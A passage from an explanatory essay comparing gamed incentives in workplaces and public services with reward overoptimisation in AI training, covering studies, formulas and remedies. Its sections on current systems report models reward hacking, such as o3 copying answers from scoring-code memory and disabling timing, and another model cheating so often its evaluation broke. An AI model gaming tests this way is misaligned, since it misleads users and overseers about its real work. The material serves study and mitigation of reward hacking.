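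*Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) reviewed the research on schemes that reward training agencies for their success rates. Most of the evidence showed that the schemes did not lead agencies to increase the average benefit of training, but did lead them to favor the most employable applicants, known as skimming, and to time their reports to improve their measured results. Skimming is not always wasteful, because the most employable applicants may sometimes benefit most from training, but an agency paid for its success rate has no reason to find out whether they do.

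### Waiting times in English hospitals

The best evidence that a crude target can work comes from England's National Health Service. According to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from Britain's Office of Health Economics, the government lowered its limit on waits for planned hospital treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Under the policy, which critics called "targets and terror", hospitals received public ratings and managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs.

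*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the policy. It measures how the share of patients waiting more than six, nine or twelve months changed in each country. Long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed between the two. A seminar briefing from OHE (2016) puts the improvement at about 6 or 7 percentage points for waits of more than six months.

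The University of Bristol's research summary, *Do Waiting time targets work?*, reports that shorter waits fell too, although the policy did not focus on them. This suggests that hospitals did not cut long waits simply by treating patients just before the deadline and making everyone else wait longer. OHE adds that a follow-up study found no harm to quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

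One reason for the success may be that the measure was already close to the goal. Patients want a shorter wait for its own sake, whereas an exam mark matters mainly as a sign of learning. In a later paper, Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may also work better when people widely agree that performance needs to improve.

The political scientists Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood were more doubtful. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they compared the policy with Soviet planning, which also combined targets with terror and succeeded early on before it collapsed. They argued that such systems rest on the assumptions that part of performance can represent the whole and that gaming doesn't matter.

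By 2005, family doctors were supposed to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. *Performance targets*, a short guide to the problem, draws on Bevan and Hood's work to report that many practices responded by refusing to book appointments more than two or three days ahead. Patients who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to ring again later. The guide also describes Hood's *ratchet effect*, in which managers hold back this year because a good result may bring a harder target next year. Managers have an obvious reason to do this when the government tightens a limit almost every year.

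In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood divide performance measures into "dials", such as waiting times, and "tin openers", such as death rates, which are imperfect and often give false alarms or false reassurance. They say there are no usable data for much of the clinical quality of health care. The finding that quality did not suffer depends on death and readmission rates, which are good evidence against serious harm but could easily miss hurried consultations or poorer pain relief. The fall in waiting times looks genuine, but its full effect on the quality of care is uncertain.

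### Speed and quality in factories and windscreen repair

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues used an experiment in Chinese factories to test Holmström and Milgrom's prediction that rewarding one task draws effort from others. They offered workers a bonus for quantity, which managers could observe, and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. An earlier version of the paper lists more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers.

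Hong and colleagues report that the results depended on how workers were normally paid. Workers on a flat base wage produced much more under the bonus, but quality fell sharply. Those already paid a piece rate produced only slightly more, and quality didn't change. The fall in quality among flat-wage workers is a clear case of effort substitution, because they had been taking care without being paid for it and shifted that effort to producing more.

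The other group's ordinary pay already rewarded speed, so these workers may have given up some quality before the experiment began. Their results therefore don't show that piece rates are harmless, because a study that strengthens an existing incentive can miss the damage that incentive has already done.

Safelite, the American windscreen company that Gibbons used as his counterexample to Kerr, had a much better experience with piece rates. Before adopting them, it paid installers by the hour. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a business-school case, Hall, Lazear and Madigan quote the chief executive's complaint that installers were on the clock for eight hours but spent only two and a half of them fitting windscreens, not counting travel.

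Safelite, an auto glass company, moved to piece rates between 1994 and 1995. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) used the company's records to compare output before and after the change. The sample was about 3,000 workers, according to a ShareWillow company blog post, *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and profits also rose. An earlier version of the paper estimated gains of about 20 to 36 per cent, depending on what Lazear held constant. About half of each worker's own improvement went to that worker as higher wages.

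MIT Sloan's *Safelight Autoglass*, a set of teaching slides, rounds the overall gain to 40 per cent and attributes half of it to the same people producing more and half to better workers joining the company. The second half is also selection, but a useful kind, because piece rates attracted the workers Safelite wanted.

Piece rates could have led to careless work at Safelite because they rewarded quantity. But according to Living Economics, an economics education site, faults were easy to detect and a computer system traced each job to its installer, who had to redo a bad job at his own expense. Suppose a careful job takes 60 minutes, a rushed one takes 45, and an installer spends an unpaid hour on every job that comes back. If one rushed job in ten comes back, rushing takes 51 minutes per job on average, so he earns more by hurrying. If more than a quarter come back, rushing takes over 60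 minutes on average, so he earns more by working carefully.

The idle time also helped. Installers could fit more windscreens by using hours that had produced nothing, without taking effort away from careful work.

Lazear studied one firm before and after a change it had chosen to make, without the random assignment used in Kenya. But chance or an unusually high number of broken windscreens could not easily explain a gain this large, and profits also rose, which suggests that hidden costs did not cancel it out.

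Safelite is probably not a typical firm, though. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* attributes a long decline in piece rates to a shift towards more varied products and stricter quality and delivery standards, with the same workers doing both easy-to-observe and hard-to-observe tasks. If firms drop piece rates where they cause trouble, the schemes that remain will look safer than those they gave up.

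### What makes the distortion large

The strength of a reward, on its own, poorly predicts how much distortion it causes. Safelite's installers earned much of their income from piece rates, yet the quality of their work seems to have held up. In Chicago, cheating rose even though teachers could earn no bonus and the city reconstituted no elementary school on probation during the period Jacob and Levitt studied.

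Whether anyone checks quality seems to matter more. Safelite and the Chinese factories both paid for quantity, but a Safelite installer who fitted a windscreen badly had to do an unpaid job, while a factory worker lost nothing by rushing. A check has to affect the worker's reward or prospects to protect quality, so the secret inspections in China could only measure the loss.

The difficulty and risk of manipulation also matter. A Kenyan family paid about $2 for a pupil to sit the exams, so persuading pupils to take part was much easier than teaching them more. A training agency only had to leave a file open to raise its score. Cheating in Chicago was riskier, and it was most common where supervision was weakest. People seem to take the easiest and safest route to a higher score, and the distortion is large when that route does little to advance the target.

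Thresholds add to the problem by making a tiny change in the measure worth a great deal. A Chicago school with 300 pupils was put on probation if fewer than 45 read at the national norm, so a few altered answers could decide its status. A school far above the line had nothing to gain from altering them. Holmström's salesperson with a monthly target faces a similar incentive. But the English hospitals also had a threshold and still reduced waits that were well within it, so thresholds don't always cause distortion.

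The studies are too few to separate these influences or to show how large distortion usually is. Researchers often choose schemes where they already suspect gaming, and they report results in units that can't be compared, such as a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, a cheating rate of 4 to 5 per cent and a 44 per cent rise in output.

### Limits of evidence from people

Even these figures reflect what people did with limited time and skill. Some Kenyan teachers didn't fully realise until the first award ceremony that absent pupils reduced their chance of a prize. The effect on the scores used to award prizes grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. The scheme then ended, so we don't know what teachers would have learned to do with more time.

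The cheating that Jacob and Levitt could detect was also fairly crude. The quickest method, altering the same run of answers for many pupils, leaves an obvious pattern. A teacher who altered a few different answers on each sheet would often have escaped detection. Their estimate is therefore a minimum even for Chicago's teachers, and would be a poor guide to what someone with more patience or a better understanding of statistics could do.

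Most teachers also had reasons not to cheat that were unrelated to the scoring rule. They might have thought it wrong or feared for their reputation and career, and Chicago disciplined a number of staff after the retests. These restraints work like the mechanic's conscience in the Sears example.

A training algorithm has no reputation to protect and can test many more variations than a teacher could. But Yudelson and Ivanov's models often failed to find an available exploit, so a trained system won't necessarily game a measure more than people do. The figures for people aren't an upper limit on the distortion a stronger optimiser could cause. They also don't show how the target changes as optimisation pressure increases, because most of the studies compare only one or two strengths of incentive.

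## Whether true performance falls as a system is optimised harder

AI researchers can increase the optimisation pressure on a measure in many small steps, which no employer could do with a bonus. Measuring true performance is harder, because having people judge a model's answers at every step would cost too much. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a model in place of human judges.

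### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the "gold" model, whose scores are V by definition. Gao and his co-authors took pairs of answers and labelled the one with the higher gold score as the better of the two. They then fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs. A smaller model's score is P. Finally, they optimised a language model against P and recorded how the gold score changed.

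They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

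best-of-n: V = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(A − B log d)

V starts at zero, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. (Gao and his co-authors write α and β for A and B.) The table shows the best-of-n curve for A = 1 and B = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
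| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve peaks at d = A/2B, where V is A²/4B, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), about 37 per cent of the distance at which it returns to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is known to be wrong for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

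True performance peaked higher with larger reward models. Under reinforcement learning, A was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while B shrank as the size grew. If A is 1 and B falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, and V at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced the fall, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

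A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given d. It only kept the language model from moving as far, much as stopping training early would have. This result may depend on the training settings.

### Lost value and wasted effort

The best-of-n curve rises, peaks and falls, like the surplus in the linear model of Baker and Gibbons, which is 5b − 5b² when f is (2, 1) and g is (1, 3). In that model, the falling term is the cost of the agent's effort, and V itself is 5b, which keeps rising with b. In the experiment, the falling term, Bd², is target value that the training has destroyed, so the peak matters even to a designer who cares only about V. The closer economic parallel is the example in which the harm from selling unneeded repairs grew with the square of the sales.

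Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different kinds of error. Independent, normally distributed error would slow the rise in V without reversing it, which is consistent with A being smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attribute most of B to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

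The experiment's gold model leaves out an important problem with human judges, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. This creates a second gap, between what the judges choose and what they want.

### Sudden changes in larger networks

A designer who could measure V would see a smooth peak coming, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulations (motorway traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game) and trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell under five of the nine functions. In four of those cases, it dropped sharply at a particular size as the system switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this shift a *phase transition*.

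One of the four rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. Smaller networks drove a self-driving car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

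True performance can fall without the proxy rising. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic system control its acceleration more finely, the proxy stayed roughly constant while true performance fell, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

A flawed proxy can also work well. In the video game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true score came from points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so V rose with P. Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so their rate of five failures in nine is weak evidence of how often real reward functions fail.

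Gao and colleagues found less risk in using a larger model. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is compatible with the result from Pan and colleagues, who let each network find the best policy it could, whereas Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from their starting behaviour. The comparison by Gao and colleagues also covers only two model sizes.

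Evidence on recent models is mixed too. MIRI reports that more capable models generally cheated more in a study by the software company Cursor and on the benchmark ImpossibleBench. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT models in the Cursor study and Anthropic's Claude models on ImpossibleBench. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

### The limit set by the data

Gao and his co-authors could not find a simple rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the designer allows.

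Their model treats training as a choice from a long list of answers, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain then has two limits:

- A model that stays within K of its starting behaviour can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. If a share p of answers suits any given question, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

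When σ and p are both 1, the gain can be at most 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 per cent. The designer should let K grow in line with log(pM), since a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Curves based on √log M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest gold score. Curves based on log M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons contained random errors. The results are therefore good evidence that more data brings sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root.

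They recorded the highest point each reward model reached, so their rule doesn't predict how far V falls afterwards. Their proof does suggest why it falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's value, given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers V on average, because an answer that nobody has compared gets only an average score. Scarce data alone would therefore make V level off, and V would fall only if the reward model overrated some answers, such as unfamiliar ones.

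Researchers can also calculate how much improvement is guaranteed, whatever the errors look like. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the smallest change in V that is consistent with a given correlation between P and V under the starting behaviour. Suppose that correlation is 0.9, P is normally distributed, and training raises its average with the least possible KL divergence. In standard deviations, the results are:

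| Rise in P | Rise in V if the relation holds | Guaranteed change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.80 | −1.27 |

The guarantee peaks even if V doesn't. For behaviour that the starting system never produces, the correlation gives no guarantee at all.

### Cheating in current systems

No gold model exists for the real work people want from AI systems. Evaluators rely on tests instead, and current systems exploit those as well. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program, and the scoring code would compare the program's output with the correct answer. o3's program found the correct answer in the scoring code's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so that it seemed almost infinitely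 fast.

METR detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on the HCAST set of tasks. On another set, RE-Bench, cheating was more than 43 times as common, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function or because the tasks were harder. Both rates are probably underestimates. When METR tried two detection methods on an earlier model's runs, it found five cases of cheating in total, but only two of them were detected by both methods.

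Ignorance doesn't explain much of this behaviour. The boat-racing system had no concept of a race, but when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program respected the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. METR tried each reworded instruction only 20 times, and the results for any two differ by at most five runs.

People who did the same tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. High scores brought the models no reward, because an evaluation doesn't change them. METR infers that training had rewarded similar cheating and that the models continued it in the evaluation.

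According to MIRI, a later study by OpenAI and Apollo Research connects this behaviour more directly with optimisation pressure. When the user's wishes and the grading algorithm conflicted, o3 increasingly favoured the algorithm as training went on.

### One model, three time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way, and METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates.

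| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

A model might attempt ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours, solving three honestly, failing two honestly and cheating on five. Its success rate would be 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if METR discards those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its horizon would therefore be below 20 hours under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above 20 hours under the other two.

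The model's real success rate could be anywhere between 30 and 80 per cent, depending on how many of the five tasks it could have solved honestly. Repeating the test wouldn't narrow the range if the model cheated again. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't. Doing so also removed all of METR's data for several of the most informative long tasks.

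METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is right for a customer who needs working software. But it can badly underestimate what the model could do if it stopped cheating, which matters to anyone assessing its dangers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A reader could mistake this for a plateau in ability when it may only reflect more cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

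### How much information a proxy must carry

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a far more capable system, which knows its environment and carries out whatever plan scores highest. They ask how much a proxy would have to convey about V for such a system to be safe. Their results apply to *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions.

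Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. In the first, a system acts without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a highly capable system pursues a goal unrelated to V and rearranges the world to suit that goal. They assume that the second baseline is much worse than the first.

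Their first theorem states that a proxy can keep V above the threshold only if

information about V in the proxy ≥ D/q

The information is in bits. q is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It compares two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and one that lands heads with probability equal to the average value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half that value's standard deviation.

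If the threshold is 0.5 and the second probability is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons or some other source of information, such as the text developers first trained the reward model on.

The formula divides by q because the designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the system can reach. If the system can reach each safe outcome in one environment in a million, the proxy must rank about a million safe outcomes highly to leave the system a safe option.

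Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is too large to meet in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. At a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if the second probability is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

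The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another, and that V is independent of what the system can reach. But people's preferences are related across outcomes, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes of equal value and redefines q as the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

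Suppose a group contains a million safe outcomes, each reachable with a chance of one in a million. If they are all reachable in the same environments, q, the chance that the system can reach at least one of them, stays at one in a million. If their chances are independent, q rises to 63 per cent, and the minimum information falls from 2.3 million bits to about four. An electricity company, for example, can succeed through any of the many sequences of events in which the lights stay on.

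Their third theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit will raise V above the harmless baseline if the system optimises it gently enough. The theorem holds only if some policies that look equally good beforehand turn out better than others. It doesn't establish that every poor proxy is useful, or how gently the system must optimise.

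If all policies look equally good beforehand and such a proxy contains too little information to be safe when fully optimised, the theorems together imply that optimising it harder first raises true performance and then lowers it. But the theorems may not cover today's language models, which developers train for a limited time and then release with their parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a frozen system can behave as though it were still maximising an objective.

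### Peaks, plateaus and collapses

The main accounts of distortion make different predictions about V as pressure increases.

| Account | Prediction for V |
|---|---|
| Linear model, where the measure partly matches the target | Rises steadily |
| Independent, normally distributed error | Rises, but more slowly than P |
| Independent error with a heavy tail | Can peak, then return towards its starting level |
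| Best possible estimates from limited data | Levels off |
| Omitted attributes that compete for resources | Can peak, then fall as far as their floors allow |
| Fully capable system, too little information in the proxy | Ends below the safety threshold |

The fall in gold scores rules out a steady rise and a plateau in the setting Gao et al. studied. It doesn't show which remaining account is correct, because several allow performance to peak and then fall.

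A better test is whether V ends up below its starting level. If error is independent of V, a better answer is always more likely to be selected than a worse one, so selection can't push V below the original average. Independent error therefore can't explain why the systems trained by Laidlaw and colleagues did worse than the base policy. For that to happen, the proxy must omit something that matters, or its errors must favour bad behaviour.

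Pan and colleagues' results show that a flawed proxy doesn't always lower V in the end, and that a smooth early trend doesn't always continue. We can't use METR's results to choose between the accounts, because the cheating has made its estimate of V unreliable.

Nobody has tested the final row of the table, because that would require a system far more capable than any in these experiments. The best-of-n curve falls without limit only when extrapolated beyond the 60,000 answers that Gao and his co-authors tried. Wang and colleagues observe that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse. More often, a model learns to look good to whoever is judging it, so the decline is easy to miss.

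## Which economic remedies carry over to reward functions

Economists' remedies for distorted incentives usually rely on some fact about the agent, for example that he dislikes risk, has limited time, expects to deal with the same employer next year, or cares about the work. A trained model has some of these features and lacks others, so a remedy that works in a firm may have no effect in training.

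### Weaker incentives

Holmström and Milgrom advise an employer to lower the bonus when it draws effort away from unmeasured work. The designer of a reward function can do much the same by stopping training early or by raising the KL penalty, which is equivalent to shrinking every reward.

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far a model moves without changing its direction. If the true objective V is 2a₁ + a₂ and the proxy P is a₁ + 3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of two actions, a smaller reward still produces three units of the second action for each unit of the first. Limiting the movement helps only if V would otherwise rise and then fall, and a designer can't tell where V peaks without measuring it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no better than early stopping, and with heavy-tailed rewards it may not protect V at all.

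Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different penalty, called ORPO, which penalizes a system for dividing its time among situations and actions differently from the base policy. Liu and colleagues tested ORPO in a simulation of pandemic policy, where its true reward was −12.8, lower than the base policy's −12.0. ORPO's usual procedure even uses the true reward to set the strength of the penalty, which no designer could do in practice.

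### A penalty for the worst case

Liu and colleagues developed an alternative, Max-Min, which doesn't take the proxy at face value. It considers every reward function that has a chosen correlation, r, with P under the base policy, and trains the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This amounts to maximising

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the rise in average proxy reward, in standard deviations, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how differently the new and base policies distribute their time over situations and actions. The result is the guaranteed change in V, as in the earlier table for a correlation of 0.9.

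Suppose r is 0.6 and two policies both raise P by 1. The first, with a χ² of 1.25, is sure to raise V by at least 0.2, but the second, with a χ² of 2, could lower V by 0.2. ORPO penalizes all of χ², whereas Max-Min subtracts p² from χ² and so penalizes only changes in behaviour that don't help to raise P.

The tests covered four simulations and a language model. For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied P and one with 8 billion supplied V. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations of reward, with the base policy at zero.

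| Test | True reward, base policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

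Max-Min beat the base policy on true reward in all five tests, and its worst case was better than ORPO's in each. But ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. Max-Min's worst cases were all negative, so it never guaranteed an improvement on the base policy. These figures leave out behaviour that the base policy never showed.

A second version assumes that the designer knows which features matter but not how much. This rules out many far-fetched reward functions, and it raised the worst case to 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic one. The worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues recalculated it with the features of the true reward, which included journey time and political cost. The guarantee therefore depended on the designer listing the right features.

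The designer also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of the four simulations, and Max-Min earned less true reward than the base policy in 23 of the 36 cases. They aimed to choose the value with the best worst case, which doesn't require knowing V, and their choices all beat the base policy. How they applied this rule is less clear in the tomato simulation, where six other values had better reported worst cases than the one they chose.

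They suggest that a designer could instead estimate r from a sample for which she can measure V. With 100 independent cases and an estimate of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. That would be too wide for the traffic simulation, where Max-Min beat the base policy at 0.4 but not at 0.5 or 0.6.

### More measures

An employer without a congruent measure may be able to build one by combining several distorted measures. Feltham and Xie (1994) analysed how to combine measures to reduce both distortion and risk. Thiele (2007) adds in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* that an employer with enough suitable measures can remove the distortion completely.

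Take the earlier example, where V = 2a₁ + a₂ and P₁ = a₁ + 3a₂, and add a second measure, P₂ = a₁. If the bonuses are b₁ and b₂, the agent chooses a₁ = b₁ + b₂ and a₂ = 3b₁. The first best is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, which requires b₁ = 1/3 and b₂ = 5/3.

| Reward | a₁ | a₂ | V | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best bonus on P₁ alone (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best bonus on P₂ alone (2) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
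| Best equal bonus on both (0.54) | 1.08 | 1.62 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1/3 on P₁ and 5/3 on P₂ | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Neither measure is congruent, and P₂ ignores the second action, but with the right weights the two together reproduce V exactly. Equal bonuses on both measures do worse than a bonus on P₂ alone.

The remedy works when some combination of the measures responds to each action in the same proportions as V does. With two actions, any two measures that aren't proportional to each other are enough in theory, but in practice they also need to be quite different. If the second measure were a₁ + 2.8a₂, the right bonuses would be −23 and 25. If that measure's true response to the second action were 2.9 instead of 2.8, those bonuses would raise a₂ from 1 to 3.5 and turn the surplus of 2.5 into a loss of about 0.6.

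Designers often average the scores of several reward models, called an *ensemble*. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one model, so an answer is less likely to be selected because one model happened to overrate it. But models fitted to similar human judgements are likely to share their larger mistakes. For example, if two models use the scores a₁ + 3a₂ and a₁ + 2.8a₂, any average of them still rewards the second action about three times as much as the first.

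In the language model test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble raised true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller gain than ORPO or Max-Min produced. The ensemble method came from a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and co-authors. The paper's title states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

A *rubric*, which scores an answer separately on several criteria, is closer to what Feltham and Xie described. One criterion might measure accuracy and another whether the model admits uncertainty. But someone has to set the weights, and the correct weights depend on how each action affects V and each score. Adding a criterion can also shift effort instead of increasing it. Thiele cites a business school at the University of Rochester that changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching got much better, but research output declined.

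### Uncertainty about what will be rewarded

Students who know the exam questions in advance can skip the rest of the syllabus. Jeremy Bentham used this argument in 1830 to defend keeping the content of civil service exams secret, and Bevan and Hood applied it to hospital targets. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when such secrecy is worthwhile.

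Ederer and colleagues model an agent who has two tasks and finds one easier, but only he knows which. The principal wants him to do both. If she announces equal bonuses, he does only the easier task. They prove that no menu of announced linear bonuses will make the agent work on both tasks whichever one he finds easier. The principal can instead toss a coin to decide which task earns the bonus, and hide the result from the agent until he has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk will then divide his effort so that he earns something either way.

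Suppose effort on the harder task is 1.2 times as costly, and the task chosen by the coin toss pays 2 per unit. With a risk aversion of 1, the agent puts 0.46 units of effort into the easier task and 0.37 into the harder one. With a risk aversion of 0.2, he puts in 0.66 and 0.21. An agent who is indifferent to risk puts 1 unit into the easier task and none into the harder one, because he values the coin toss the same as a certain bonus of 1 per unit on each task.

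Opacity therefore helps only if three conditions hold:

- The agent knows something about the tasks that the principal doesn't.
- He dislikes risk enough to spread his effort.
- The principal values balanced effort enough to pay for the extra risk he bears.

Ederer and colleagues show that if any of these three conditions fails, some announced scheme is better than opacity. Even when all three hold, the benefits of opacity don't always outweigh its drawbacks. But opacity beats every announced linear scheme if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other and the principal cares enough about balance between them.

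Training normally doesn't meet the second condition, because the usual methods maximise average reward. A designer who picks one of two graders at random for each answer rewards the average of their scores, plus some noise. Random grading by P₁ or P₂ would therefore push a model in the same direction as the equal bonuses in the table above.

But a designer can get the benefit of the coin toss without randomizing. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed nonlinear contract could replace it at lower cost, but they set this option aside because such contracts are complicated and hard for people to understand. That objection doesn't apply to a training algorithm, which can optimize a reward without understanding it. The designer could have both graders score every answer and reward only the lower score, so that a model gains nothing by raising the higher one. This would still fail if both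 graders made the same mistake.

METR's tests of o3 suggest that a model may cheat more when it can read the scoring code, so hiding the code can reduce cheating. This protects a final evaluation better than it protects training, because training moves a model towards whatever scores well even if the model never sees the code.

### Bans and separate jobs

Just as an employer can ban activities that compete with work, a designer can deny a model access to the internet, the test files or the scoring program. Epoch AI similarly deletes a project's later history before a test. This remedy carries over well because it doesn't depend on pay or risk aversion. Preventing cheating may also reduce wider misconduct, as it did in Anthropic's study.

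However, a designer can ban only what she has thought of. Bans can also make a model less useful. For example, a programming assistant without internet access can't check the latest documentation.

The economic case for separating tasks is weaker in training than in a firm, because a model's tasks may not compete at all. But if training on tests that a model can cheat sometimes leads to misconduct elsewhere, designers may have a reason that employers lack, since a separate system for checkable work could contain the damage. Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success, so it is hard to judge how much this would help.

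Some jobs can't be divided. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) considers a chief executive who splits a budget between profit and environmental projects. The split is a single decision, so the firm can't give half of it to someone else. A medical answer that has to be both accurate and clear about any uncertainty has the same problem.

### Judgement and repeated dealing

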